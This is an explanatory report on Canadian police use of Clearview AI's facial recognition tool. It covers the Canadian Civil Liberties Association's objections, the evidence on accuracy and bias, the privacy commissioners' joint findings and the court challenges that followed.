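# The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's response to police use of Clearview AI

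## How Canadian police came to use Clearview AI

Clearview AI is a New York company that sells facial recognition software, which turns a face in an image into numbers and compares them with those of other faces to find likely matches. Between October 2019 and July 2020, officers from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, and dozens of other Canadian forces searched the company's database of photos copied from the internet. Most used free accounts, and the public did not know about the searches until early 2020. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA), an independent non-profit rights organisation founded in 1964, was among the critics. It works in the courts, before legislative committees and in classrooms, and CCLA's *About Us* lists police accountability among its long-standing concerns.

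### How the tool works

Four privacy regulators (the federal one and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta) later investigated the company together. Their report, *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2021), gives the fullest account of the process, which has four steps.

Clearview builds its database by scraping, the automated copying of images and data from websites. Its crawler visits public web pages and collects any image that appears to contain a face, along with the image's title and description and the page's address. The company told the regulators that the crawler skips anything behind a privacy setting and obeys robots.txt, a file website owners can use to tell crawlers to keep out. Clearview stores what it collects indefinitely, so a photo can stay in the database after its owner has taken it off the web.

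A neural network then converts each face into a vector of 512 numbers that represent its features. When a police officer uploads a photo of someone to identify, the same network produces a vector for that photo, and the software compares it with every vector in the database. The officer receives a list of thumbnails that seem to show the same person, each with a link to the page where Clearview found it. Clearview said that it holds no names, addresses or dates of birth, but a linked social media profile or employer's staff page often gives the person's name.

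In a disclaimer reproduced in the Toronto Police Service's internal report *Clearview AI* (27 March 2020), the company described its results as "indicative and not definitive" and told officers to confirm them by other means. Clearview also said its employees would not go to court to explain how the system works.

### From free trials to withdrawal

The tool spread largely through individual officers. BuzzFeed News obtained Clearview's client records in February 2020 and found that people at 2,228 organisations in 27 countries had run nearly 500,000 searches. Most of these organisations were on free trials, which typically lasted 30 days. Clearview gave trials to officers with a police email address and encouraged them to invite colleagues and search as much as possible. Several organisations told the reporters that they had no Clearview users, but found some when they asked their staff.

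The RCMP began using Clearview AI on 24 October 2019, according to Public Safety Canada's briefing note *Facial Recognition Lawsuit* (2020). The force's National Child Exploitation Crime Centre, which investigates online sexual abuse of children, held two paid licences. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found in *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021) that RCMP members also had 17 trial accounts. Together, the paid and trial accounts covered national headquarters and divisions in British Columbia, Alberta, Manitoba and New Brunswick.

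On 18 January 2020 the New York Times described how Clearview had built its database and reported that hundreds of North American police agencies were using it, including some in Canada that it did not name. Global News asked 11 Canadian agencies whether they used Clearview. The Toronto, Calgary and Edmonton forces said that they used or were considering facial recognition, but not Clearview's. Halifax police said that they used no facial recognition at all. The Ontario Provincial Police would not name its supplier, the Montreal police would neither confirm nor deny, and the RCMP declined to discuss its tools. Later that month the RCMP wrongly told the federal commissioner that it had not used Clearview.

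All four denials proved wrong. Toronto police reversed theirs in mid-February, saying that some members had been "informally testing" the software since October, as Timm reported in *Toronto police admit to using Clearview AI's facial recognition tool*. On 21 February the four regulators announced their joint investigation of the company. Most other forces reversed their denials only after hackers stole Clearview's entire client list, a theft the company confirmed to Fortune (2020) on 26 February. By then the CCLA had filed access to information requests with several forces, and its *Clearview AI engaged in mass surveillance* says that replies of "no responsive records" were arriving at about the time of the leak.

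The next day, the RCMP (2020) acknowledged that its child exploitation centre had used Clearview AI for about four months, in 15 cases, which had led to the identification and rescue of two children. It added that "a few units" elsewhere in the force had tried the tool in a limited way. This contradicted what the force had earlier told the media, which Public Safety Canada's *Facial Recognition* (2020) attributed to an error by the RCMP. On 28 February, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *OPC launches investigation into RCMP’s use of facial recognition technology* (2020) announced a second inquiry, this one into the RCMP's use of the tool.

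That same day, Patriquin (2020) summarised the leak's revelations in *Dozens of Canadian police forces have used Clearview AI facial recognition*. The users included police in Regina, London and Cornwall and the police service of Via Rail, the passenger railway. Nine forces had first denied using Clearview. Canadian entities were Clearview's largest group of clients outside the United States, and they included the pharmacy chain Rexall, which had taken a trial for its loss-prevention unit.

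Clearview told the regulators that it cut off every Canadian user except the RCMP in March 2020. The RCMP kept its access for another four months. On 3 July the company announced that it was ending its Canadian business, and the regulators published the news three days later in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Clearview AI ceases offering its facial recognition technology in Canada* (2020), which described the RCMP as the last remaining client. No regulator or court had ordered Clearview to leave, and the law firm Torys' *BC court requires Clearview AI's facial recognition software to comply with provincial* (2025) notes that the company has said it means to come back.

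### The Toronto case

Toronto offers the closest view of how officers adopted the tool, because the force surveyed its own members afterwards and wrote up the results.

The force already had a fairly restrictive facial recognition system. In May 2019 the chief, Mark Saunders, reported on it to the Police Services Board, which oversees the force. The software, supplied by NEC, compared images of suspects only with a database of about 1.5 million arrest photos. Only six people, all trained by the FBI, could use it. The force carried out a privacy impact assessment (a review of a programme's privacy risks and legal compliance) in 2017 and bought the system in March 2018 for $451,718. Ontario's privacy commissioner at the time, Brian Beamish, told Global News that his office had found no compliance problems with it.

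None of those limits applied to Clearview. In October 2019, members of the force's child exploitation section attended a two-week victim identification meeting in the Netherlands, where the FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security demonstrated the tool. A Toronto detective tried it there on real Toronto cases and made progress on several. By 29 October the section had a free trial, and by 31 October officers in the intelligence branch were also using it. Officers asked Clearview for more information, and the company sent an accuracy test, a "legal verification", testimonials and prices. Its website, as the Toronto Police Service quoted it, claimed independent verification of compliance with US federal, state and local law, but this did not cover Canadian law.

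On 11 December the section presented Clearview to about 100 people at an internal conference for investigators from sex crimes, homicide and financial crimes, and registrations rose. The force first sought outside legal advice on 30 January 2020, after the press coverage, when two officers met Crown attorneys, the province's prosecutors. On the same day the section asked Clearview to delete each uploaded photo and its results within 24 hours of a search, and the company agreed orally. This protected some very sensitive images but also removed most of the record that could later have been used to check what officers said about their searches.

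Senior command learned of the trial on 4 February, and Saunders, the chief, learned of it on 5 February. He ordered an immediate stop. Whoever issued the January denial to the press may therefore not have known about the trial, but by then detectives had been using the tool for almost three months. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario first heard of it from the force on 5 February. Nine officers opened Clearview after the chief's order and said that they had been unaware of the order. On 6 March the chief's office issued a broader order against using any artificial intelligence tool that the force and its board had not approved.

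The figures became public when a reporter obtained the internal report by appealing the handling of an access request. CBC News' *Toronto police used Clearview AI facial recognition software in 84 investigations* is based on that report. Clearview's records listed 145 Toronto accounts, including one duplicate, and 115 of the account holders had run a total of 2,827 searches in three and a half months. By comparison, the chief had reported in May 2019 that the mugshot system had been used for 2,591 searches since its purchase.

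| Toronto police and Clearview, October 2019 to February 2020 | |
|---|---|
| Officers who ran searches | 115 |
| Of these, officers who used it in investigations | 51 |
| Of these, officers who only tested it or trained with it | 64 |
| Searches | 2,827 |
| Investigations in which officers used it | 84 |
| Investigations that it advanced | 25 |
| Suspects, victims and witnesses identified or located | 4, 12 and 2 |

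Officers searched for suspects more often than for victims (31 per cent of searches against 20 per cent), yet they identified or located three times as many victims as suspects. Ten of those victims had been sexually abused as children. The results support the claim that the tool helped in child sexual abuse cases, but give much weaker support to its use in the frauds, robberies, drug cases and break-ins on which officers also tried it. Nearly half of all searches were not for an investigation. The breakdown by purpose relies on officers' answers to an email survey by colleagues, although members of the review team or supervisors inspected the officers' notes for the 25 investigations that advanced.

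### The scale across the country

The national figures are less certain. In their joint investigation, the regulators put Clearview's database at more than three billion images and considered it a "relative certainty" that millions showed people in Canada. They learned from Clearview's submissions that police and other organisations across the country had 48 accounts and had run thousands of searches through them. Only the RCMP had paid, which Clearview argued made its Canadian presence slight. The regulators replied that the whole purpose of a trial is to win a customer, and that the company had publicly named Canada as part of its core market.

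Each of the 48 accounts most likely represents an organisation or a unit. They cannot all be individuals, since Toronto alone had three times as many users. The regulators noted that each trial account was used for tens or hundreds of searches, and in one case thousands. The last figure would fit Toronto's total if the whole force counted as one account.

*Weak Privacy, Weak Procurement* (Stevens and Brandusescu, 2021) gives different numbers: over 30 police forces, 150 accounts and 3,400 searches. The number of forces agrees with the press reports, but the other two figures are too low for a national total. They would leave about five accounts and fewer than 600 searches for all forces outside Toronto combined, when the RCMP alone had at least 19 accounts and, by Clearview's count, 521 searches. As of April 2021, no government body had published a list of the forces involved.

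### Which law binds whom

In 2020, no Canadian statute dealt specifically with police use of facial recognition. Several general laws applied, depending on who was handling the photos.

As a private company, Clearview was subject to the federal Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) and the equivalent private-sector privacy laws of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. These laws generally require a company to get a person's consent before collecting or using information about them. Quebec also requires an organisation to notify the regulator when it creates a database of biometric data, meaning measurements of the body such as facial vectors. Clearview disputed that any of these laws applied to a business in the United States.

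The RCMP is subject to a different statute, the Privacy Act, which covers federal government institutions. Section 4 allows an institution to collect personal information only if it "relates directly to an operating program or activity". Government policy also requires institutions to complete a privacy impact assessment for new or substantially changed programmes that involve personal information. The Act also covers RCMP officers who work under contract as local police in eight provinces, three territories and more than 150 municipalities, because their employer is still a federal institution.

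Municipal and provincial forces fall under provincial public-sector laws. Toronto police are subject to Ontario's Municipal Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act, which the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario also applied in a dispute over York Regional Police's Clearview records. Beamish said Ontario police could collect personal information only for "legitimate, limited and specific law enforcement purposes". However, forces did not have to consult the commissioner before starting a new programme, and none of the Ontario forces appears to have done so for Clearview.

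Because of this division, four regulators could examine the company jointly, but only the federal commissioner could examine the RCMP, and neither inquiry ruled on the conduct of the Toronto police or any other local force.

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution, binds every police force in the country but does not govern a private company's own dealings. Section 8 protects people against unreasonable search or seizure, and police conduct a search when they collect information in which someone has a reasonable expectation of privacy. The Supreme Court of Canada has held that this expectation can survive even in a public place. Judges rather than privacy regulators decide section 8 claims, often when an accused person challenges the evidence at trial. The Toronto police's internal review rated the risk to the force's criminal investigations as low. Eric Neubauer,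 a defence lawyer who co-chaired the Criminal Lawyers' Association's technology committee, disagreed and told CBC News that unlawful searches could expose those cases to Charter challenges. Two Toronto prosecutions that rested partly on Clearview results were before the courts in March 2020. When CBC News published the figures, neither Neubauer nor the CCLA's privacy director, Brenda McPhail, had still seen a Canadian court examine the tool's use.

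## The CCLA's case and the remedies others proposed

The CCLA was campaigning against police facial recognition months before Canadian officers began using Clearview. On 30 May 2019 its executive director, Michael Bryant, a former attorney general of Ontario, addressed the Toronto Police Services Board about the force's mugshot system. In *Deputation on Facial Recognition System*, Bryant (2019) called the technology "carding by algorithm". In carding, which the board had already rejected, police stop people they do not suspect of any particular offence and record who they are.

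Bryant argued that facial recognition was illegal because it amounted to a warrantless search of innocent people, and compared it to fingerprinting everyone at a busy Toronto intersection during rush hour. The comparison fits cameras that scan crowds, but not the system then before the board, which searched only arrest photos. It comes closer to fitting Clearview, whose database is full of people police never had any interest in, although officers still searched for one face at a time.

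The deputation was more specific about remedies than anything the CCLA published later. Bryant asked for a moratorium, followed by a debate and vote at city council. If council voted yes, privacy commissioners would draft standards with officials, outside groups and technical experts, and council would vote again on the result. Police would need a warrant or, failing that, would have to justify each use to an independent overseer. Defendants would get affordable access to the data, and rules like those for DNA samples would govern storage. Bryant wanted advance approval because of the history of StingRays, devices that collect data from nearby mobile phones. By Bryant's account, police had used them indiscriminately, then passed off the results in their reports as anonymous tips.

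### What the forces told the CCLA

When the Clearview story broke, the CCLA filed access to information requests to check the forces' denials. The CCLA's *Facial Fingerprinting* reports that the Ontario Provincial Police, Edmonton police and Halifax police each answered that they had no matching records, and that the media then revealed all three had used Clearview. The RCMP and Calgary police asked for more time, and the press reported their use while the CCLA waited. The CCLA also wrote to three more forces after reading about them in the news. Of the nine forces it contacted, eight turned out to have used the tool.

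The figure of eight out of nine slightly overstates how much the requests tested, because the CCLA chose three of the forces after the media had exposed them. Among the six it approached first, the figure is five. That is still a poor result for a law meant to let the public find out what police are doing. Officers generally needed a police email address to get a trial account, so the forces' systems should have held some trace of the trials. The three "no records" answers were therefore probably wrong, either because staff searched badly or because they did not want to find anything. In another case under access law, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario later ordered York Regional Police to release several Clearview records to a requester.

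In its statement of 3 February 2021, the CCLA (2021) accused police of "misleading the public" and of adopting the tool without assessing its legality. It also reported the forces' defence that the chiefs who issued the denials had not known that individual officers or units had tried free versions handed out at conferences.

The defence is plausible for some forces. Toronto's chief learned of the trial only after the force had denied using Clearview. Global News reported in May 2020 that a police review in London, Ontario, had found that seven officers had accessed the software. The defence is much weaker for the RCMP, whose child exploitation centre held paid licences. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), which campaigns on rights in national security and counter-terrorism, wrote to the federal public safety minister, Bill Blair, about the RCMP's record on 8 July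 2020. ICLMG's letter, *Ban on use of facial recognition surveillance by federal law enforcement* (2020), states that the RCMP admitted using Clearview only when the media were about to publish the client list. It also cites a report in The Tyee, a British Columbia news site, that the RCMP had used some kind of facial recognition since 2002 despite earlier denials.

The ICLMG worded its accusation more carefully than the CCLA did, writing that forces had either been unaware of what their officers were doing or had knowingly misinformed the public. The evidence supports the ICLMG's version, since the public was misinformed but there is no proof that most chiefs lied. The CCLA's larger complaint of a "crisis of accountability" does not depend on proving intent, because a chief who does not know which databases detectives are searching cannot account for the searches.

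In a statement on 10 June 2021, the CCLA (2021) accused the RCMP of a "pattern of obfuscation". Its main example was that the RCMP reported 78 searches while Clearview's records listed 521. Concealment could explain the gap, but so could bad record-keeping.

In February 2021 the CCLA wrongly stated that Clearview had "sold" its tool to police forces across Canada. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial counterparts had just reported that only one agency, the RCMP, became a paying customer. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association's *Privacy Investigation Finds Law Enforcement Agencies in Canada Used Illegal Mass Surveillance* and the digital rights group OpenMedia's *Privacy Commissioners find police use of Clearview AI violated privacy rights* (2021) made a similar mistake by giving the number of accounts, 48, as the number of police agencies. The CCLA's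 error worked against its own argument, because a sale normally involves a budget, a contract and someone senior enough to sign it, while a free trial needs none of these.

### The argument for putting lawfulness first

The CCLA made its full argument in *Make the Choice*, an essay written soon after the New York Times story, and reused passages from it in both 2021 statements.

The CCLA prefers the term "facial fingerprinting" for facial recognition because a face identifies a person as a fingerprint does. A face is easier to capture than a fingerprint, since a camera can record it from a distance without the person's knowledge. The CCLA argued that, without limits, the technology would end anonymity in public and let companies, politicians, stalkers and governments follow people around. This was a warning about where the technology could lead, since officers could not track crowds with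 Clearview.

The CCLA concluded that posting a photo does not mean consenting to every use that anyone might make of it, including a police search. People who post a photo usually have an audience in mind, even if they leave the privacy settings off. The essay gives the example of someone who hopes to impress a future employer. Most reputable platforms also forbid copying photos in bulk for commercial use.

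Clearview told the regulators that it collected only what was already public, and that searching for someone's face did no more harm than searching for their name on Google. But a Google search of a name requires knowing the name, and Clearview's service is to help police find it from a photo. The consent argument still needs a limit, because detectives have long read public web pages without asking permission, and the CCLA did not object to that. Its objection makes most sense as an objection to copying and indexing millions of people's faces in case police later want to find one of them.

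The CCLA also criticized the police, arguing that if a force adopts a tool in secret, nobody outside can ask whether the force needs it, whether the benefit justifies the intrusion, or whether it is legal. The CCLA acknowledged the usual police reply that publicity about investigative tools compromises investigations. That reply is hard to reconcile with what police forces have done. In 2019, Toronto's chief gave the police board search totals for the mugshot system, and the force kept using it. Bryant had also pointed to London's Metropolitan Police, which published where, when and why it was testing facial recognition even while facing a lawsuit over it.

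Finally, the CCLA argued that the public can grant police their exceptional powers only if it trusts them to obey the law. It therefore wanted assurance that police tools were "lawfully conceived and lawfully implemented" before anyone weighed their benefits. It said Canadians should then debate whether police should use facial recognition at all, and discuss when and how only if the answer was yes.

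The argument gets much of its strength from this order of questions, because the CCLA did not have to show that Clearview was useless or inaccurate. Even a tool that worked perfectly would still be unacceptable if the company had built it unlawfully. But the order also postpones the hardest question, which is what happens in the meantime to an abused child whom a search might identify. The essay gives a general answer, that respecting Charter rights sometimes makes investigations harder and slower, and that a free society has accepted this. The CCLA did not say how long the national debate should last or who would decide when it was over.

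### Unequal error rates

The CCLA also attacked the technology's accuracy. Bryant called it "staggeringly, dangerously inaccurate" in 2019, and in February 2021 the CCLA called it "fundamentally flawed" and less accurate on faces that were Black, Brown, Indigenous, female or young. (Its June 2021 statement has the comparisons for sex and age the wrong way round, apparently by mistake.)

The best evidence comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests algorithms submitted by their developers. NIST distinguishes between false negatives, where the software fails to match two photos of the same person, and false positives, where it matches photos of two different people. In a police search, a false positive can put an innocent person under suspicion.

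In December 2019 NIST published a study of false positives and false negatives across demographic groups. Its best-known finding, which the ICLMG's letter quoted, was that false positives were 10 to 100 times more common for African American and Asian faces than for white ones. This was true of many algorithms but not all. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, pointed out that anyone could submit an algorithm, including small research groups with nothing on the market. NIST could not detect any difference in false positives between groups when some highly accurate algorithms searched a database.

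The newest results support part of what the CCLA said. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), last updated that December, describes the leading algorithms as very accurate and increasingly tolerant of poor images. It still reports more false positives for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and very young, with exceptions. The gap varies widely by algorithm. NIST estimates that one algorithm falsely matched West African women about 4 times as often as European women, and another about 60 times as often.

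Patrick Grother, who works on these tests at NIST, gave another example in *Face Recognition* (June 2026). One algorithm wrongly matched two men aged 20 to 35 about once in 24,000 comparisons when both were born in Poland, and about once in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana. Better photos would not remove such gaps. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positives occur even in pristine images, mainly because the faces are similar, and that rates can differ between groups when the training data included too few people from one of them.

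None of this measured Clearview's software as it stood in 2020. The company then relied on a test by a panel it had commissioned, which reported 100 per cent accuracy. Clearview said the test followed a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union, whose own team called the study misleading. Clearview first entered NIST's programme in late 2021. Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle* reported that the company's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, then claimed more than 99 per cent accuracy for every demographic group. That could be true even if the error rate were 0.9 per cent for one group and 0.09 per cent for another, a tenfold difference.

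Clearview submitted a newer version in June 2024, and NIST tested it on a database of 1.6 million people. It failed to rank the right person first in 0.08 per cent of searches with frontal mugshots and 4.4 per cent of searches with profile views. False positives were more common for women than for men in every age group, and about 12 times as common in one. NIST's results for these database searches do not break down Clearview's errors by race.

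The CCLA's general claim that the technology is dangerously inaccurate is therefore out of date for the best software, but its point about unequal errors still holds for many algorithms. How much the inequality matters depends on how police search. NIST notes that police systems have traditionally returned a fixed number of lookalikes, however weak the resemblance. If the person is not in the database, every face on the list is wrong, whatever the person's race, and an officer has to rule them all out. Clearview said that it returned results only for matches, which suggests it used some cut-off for similarity. But it searched more than three billion images, and with many algorithms a larger database produces more false matches.

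Officers do not always catch a false match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to misidentification by facial recognition, as of March 2026. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

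### Ban, moratorium or regulated use

The CCLA did not always ask for the same remedy.

| Date | What the CCLA asked for |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | A moratorium in Toronto, then a council vote |
| January 2020 | A moratorium until Canada has debated the technology |
| July 2020 | A ban for federal police and intelligence agencies (as co-signatory) |
| September 2020 | A moratorium in Montréal until legal protections are ready |
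| February 2021 | A moratorium until Canada has debated the technology |
| June 2021 | Neither a ban nor a moratorium; "a call for change" and public consultation on police guidelines |

The July 2020 entry is the letter to Blair, which the ICLMG and OpenMedia wrote and the CCLA endorsed with 28 other organisations. Two months later the CCLA was again asking for a moratorium, this time in Montréal. In the letter, the groups called the technology unsafe "in the absence of meaningful policy or regulation", and alongside the ban they asked for public consultation and for laws regulating facial recognition. A ban that might end once such laws exist is close to a moratorium. Law Times also blurred the two terms. Bryant gave a lecture at Lakehead University with the word "moratorium" in its title, and the legal newspaper headlined its report *CCLA’s Michael Bryant calls for ban on facial recognition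 surveillance*. The omission in the June 2021 statement is harder to interpret. The CCLA may have been concentrating on the guidelines, on which it made submissions with Privacy International that November.

The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association went further than the letter and wanted all levels of government to ban facial recognition by police and intelligence agencies. Its executive director, Harsha Walia, argued that police should not adopt a technology known for racial bias while society was trying to address racism in policing. Better software could eventually answer that objection, but ICLMG's *Canadian Government Must Ban Use of Facial Recognition by Federal Law Enforcement* argues that the technology would threaten freedom of association, assembly, expression and movement even without bias. People who expect police to identify them at a protest may stay home, especially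 if the system is accurate.

Supporters of a ban also doubted that limits would last. The letter warned that emergency measures often become permanent, and recalled that British Columbia's public car insurer had once offered to let Vancouver police use its photo database without a warrant. In 2012 the province's privacy commissioner ruled that police needed a court order. The example supports the fear that databases will be put to new uses, but it also shows a regulator stopping one such use. A ban also would not have solved the problem of chiefs not knowing what their officers were doing. Nine Toronto officers opened Clearview after their chief had ordered officers to stop using it. The letter's greatest weakness is that it does not mention the abused children whom police had identified with the tool.

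A moratorium at least leaves that question open. OpenMedia, which gathered about 10,000 signatures for one, wanted it to last until police had consulted privacy commissioners, sought approval from their oversight boards and developed a framework that respected civil liberties. OpenMedia's *The First Police Moratorium on Facial Recognition in Canada* reports that the Vancouver police committed to such a moratorium, so at least one large force thought it could manage without the technology for a time.

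Canada's privacy commissioners preferred to regulate police use of facial recognition. In their joint investigation, the four regulators condemned Clearview's methods but accepted that the technology could help police with "serious and complex crimes". The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published draft guidance for police in June 2021, prepared with its provincial and territorial counterparts. In May 2022 all of them called for legislation. They argued in the Office's *Recommended legal framework for police agencies’ use of facial recognition* (2022) that a patchwork of general statutes governed the technology, that there was little case law, and that the courts would need years to settle the questions. The CCLA's Brenda McPhail had seen no case law on Clearview.

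The commissioners wanted Parliament to limit police use of facial recognition to closely defined circumstances, such as serious crimes, according to Tech Newsday's *Canada should limit police use of facial recognition technology, say privacy commissioners* (2022). Global News' *Police can’t use facial ID technologies for mass surveillance* reports that they also wanted some uses banned outright, including mass surveillance and the monitoring of peaceful protest. Bryant had sketched a similar system of warrants and oversight for Toronto in case council voted yes. The main disagreement was over whether police could keep using the technology until new rules existed. A moratorium would stop them, whereas a call for legislation left them free to continue under the existing law.

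Police wanted to continue using facial recognition. In March 2022, McPhail spoke to the House of Commons ethics committee about the technology. At a hearing the following month, the Toronto force's chief information officer said that it had no plans for a moratorium, according to The Wire Report's *Toronto Police Service, RCMP disagree with moratorium on facial recognition technology* (2022). Clearview had already argued to the regulators that restricting its service would harm the public interest. It cited successes in cases from murder to multi-million-dollar fraud and compared its results to a witness picking someone out of a line-up, which police must then verify.

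That case is strongest for children in abuse images. A mugshot system cannot identify them because police have no arrest photos of them, but a relative's public post might. The child abuse cases that the RCMP and Toronto police reported could justify a narrow exception for trained victim-identification units, with a record of every search, but not the open access that detectives had in 2020. Even a narrow exception would require someone to hold a database large enough to include unidentified children, and Clearview built its database without asking the people in it, including children.

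## Whether Clearview's database was lawful

The CCLA's argument for putting lawfulness first depended on the claim that Clearview had broken Canadian law by copying people's photos without asking them. In early 2020, no Canadian regulator or court had yet tested that claim. The four privacy commissioners who jointly investigated Clearview agreed with it in a report dated 2 February 2021 and released the next day. Clearview has since challenged three provincial orders in court. It has lost in both provinces where judges have ruled on the merits, although in Alberta it won a constitutional point that weakens the consent rule for every company.

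### Clearview's defence

At first Clearview argued only that it did not need consent. After the commissioners sent it their preliminary findings on 29 October 2020, it began to dispute that Canadian law applied. A Canadian privacy law applies to a company abroad only if the company has a "real and substantial connection" to the country or province that made the law. Clearview said it had none, because it did its work in the United States, its photos came from all over the world and few Canadians had used its service. It added that each provincial law covered only information collected, used or disclosed entirely within that province.

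Clearview relied on an exception in PIPEDA and the private-sector privacy acts of British Columbia and Alberta, which let companies collect "publicly available" information, as defined by regulation, without consent. The federal regulation covers personal information in a publication, "including a magazine, book or newspaper", that is open to the public, if the person concerned supplied the information. Clearview told the commissioners that this definition "could hardly be broader" and included blogs, social media and any other public website.

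The company also invoked section 2(b) of the Charter, which protects freedom of expression. It argued that limits on the flow of public information infringe that freedom, so the exception for publicly available information had to be read broadly. Quebec's act has no such exception, but Clearview argued that one must be implied because the act would otherwise be invalid.

Finally, Clearview denied causing any real harm. It compared its searches to Google searches of a name, called its product essentially an image search engine, and asked why the commissioners were treating it differently from others. It said the worst that could happen to most people in the database was that police would receive a link to their photo, and that if officers then investigated the wrong person, the mistake was theirs. Police do decide whom to arrest, but Clearview was denying responsibility for cases its matches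 might spoil even though it claimed credit for those they helped to solve.

### The commissioners' answers

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its counterparts readily concluded that they had jurisdiction over Clearview. By their account, the company had marketed itself to Canadian police through promotional material, testimonials from Canadian officers and presentations to particular agencies. It did not need an office or a server in Canada to fall under their jurisdiction, because online communication takes place "both here and there". Nearly half of Canadians live in Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia, and Clearview's crawler did not filter by location, so it had undoubtedly collected photos of people in each of those provinces.

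The dispute over "publicly available" was closer. The commissioners distinguished the legal term from its everyday meaning of something anyone can see. Canadian courts treat privacy statutes as quasi-constitutional, reading the rights in them broadly and the exceptions narrowly. The commissioners also considered a social media page different from a newspaper because its content keeps changing and its owner can delete a photo or restrict who sees it. If every public web page counted as a publication, people would lose much of that control.

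The commissioners also argued that, whatever "publication" means, the exceptions would not cover many of Clearview's photos. The federal exception applies only where people have provided the information about themselves, and Alberta's only where it is reasonable to assume that they did. An automated crawler inevitably collects many photos that friends, relatives or strangers posted.

They also treated the creation of a facial vector as a separate collection of personal information, sensitive enough to require express, opt-in consent. This partly answers the comparison with Google, because someone who posts a holiday photo has not published a numerical template that lets a stranger find every other picture of the same face.

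The joint report addressed the freedom of expression argument in less depth. Quebec's commission said it could not consider whether the province's act was invalid, because Clearview had not notified the attorney general as required. It added that the company had not explained how its activities expressed any message. The joint report otherwise rejected the broad reading mainly by analysing the regulations, and did not examine the Charter question in full.

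Winning the argument on consent would not have made Clearview's database lawful, because the privacy acts also require an appropriate purpose. Under PIPEDA, a company may collect information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances, and consent cannot make an inappropriate purpose appropriate. The provincial acts have similar rules. The commissioners found that Clearview used photos for a purpose unrelated to why people had posted them, that this use would often work against those people, and that it exposed them to a risk of significant harm, although the vast majority would never be implicated in a crime. They described the business as mass identification and surveillance by a private company.

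Clearview replied that helping police was plainly legitimate. The commissioners answered that Clearview's real purpose was profit. Police have legal authority to collect information, within limits set by the Charter, and a private supplier does not gain that authority by selling to them.

Part of this reasoning is circular. The commissioners also called the purpose inappropriate because Clearview had collected photos without the required consent. If consent were not required, that point would fail, but their points about scale, children's photos and permanent storage would still hold.

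In their joint report, the commissioners declined to say whether ordinary search engines comply with the law. They raised concerns about Clearview's accuracy but made no finding on it, and they did not decide whether the company had breached the terms of the websites it scraped. Google, Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and LinkedIn had sent Clearview letters demanding that it stop, and Clearview responded that it had a right under the US Constitution to scrape public information.

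The findings on consent and purpose give the CCLA's case its strongest support. They back its view that posting a photo is not agreeing to a police search, and they mean the database was unlawful before any Canadian officer used it. The report gives less support to the CCLA's description of the technology as "fundamentally flawed", since the commissioners did not test the software.

### From recommendations to orders

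The commissioners recommended that Clearview stop offering its service to clients in Canada, stop collecting, using and disclosing images and facial vectors of people in Canada, and delete those it already held. Clearview rejected the findings. It said it was "prepared to consider" staying out of the Canadian market for another two years while the commissioners wrote guidance on artificial intelligence, and suggested that they suspend the investigation and publish nothing. During the suspension, it would use "best efforts" to limit its collection of images it could identify as Canadian.

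The commissioners published anyway, partly to make their position clear to other companies planning something similar. Clearview then confirmed that it no longer served Canadian clients but said the other two recommendations were unjustified and impossible to follow, according to the Court of Appeal for British Columbia's *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026).

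The provincial acts allow the regulators in British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec to issue binding orders, and in December 2021 all three ordered Clearview to follow the joint report's recommendations within their provinces. PIPEDA gives the federal commissioner no such power, so people in Ontario, for example, had a federal finding in their favour but no binding order. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Clearview AI ordered to comply with recommendations to stop collecting, sharing images* (2021), Daniel Therrien, then the federal commissioner, called this lack of power a significant shortcoming and said that all Canadians should have the same quick protection.

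That gap appears to have remained in late 2026. When Google refused to follow the federal commissioner's recommendations about removing certain search results, the commissioner had to ask the Federal Court for an order (Global News, *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over ‘right to be forgotten’ case*, 2026). PIPEDA was still the federal private-sector law in October 2026, when the commissioner published a code on children's privacy. The code is guidance and creates no new legal obligations (Canadian Privacy Law Blog, *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code*, 2026).

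The British Columbia order bans the service outright but requires only "best efforts" to stop collecting people's images and to delete those already held. Before issuing it, the province's commissioner asked about a lawsuit in Illinois, in which Clearview had agreed to take steps to stop collecting Illinois residents' facial data and to block clients from searching it. Clearview said it could not do the same for British Columbia but did not explain why.

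### What the courts have decided

Clearview asked the courts to review all three provincial orders. Judges in British Columbia and Alberta have ruled on the main issues.

| Issue | British Columbia | Alberta |
|---|---|---|
| Does provincial privacy law apply to Clearview? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the commissioner reasonably exclude social media from "publicly available" information? | Yes | Yes, but the court then struck words from the regulation |
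| Was Clearview's purpose inappropriate? | The commissioner's finding was reasonable | Yes |
| Does the consent rule infringe freedom of expression? | Not decided | Yes, as the regulation stood |
| Does the order stand? | Yes | Yes |

Neither province's ruling decides whether Clearview broke PIPEDA or Quebec's rules on biometric databases.

British Columbia's Supreme Court, the province's trial court, dismissed Clearview's challenge on 18 December 2024. It confirmed that scraping biometric information from social media requires consent even when the profile is public (Torys, *Saving face(s)*, 2025). Three judges of the Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed a further appeal on 18 February 2026.

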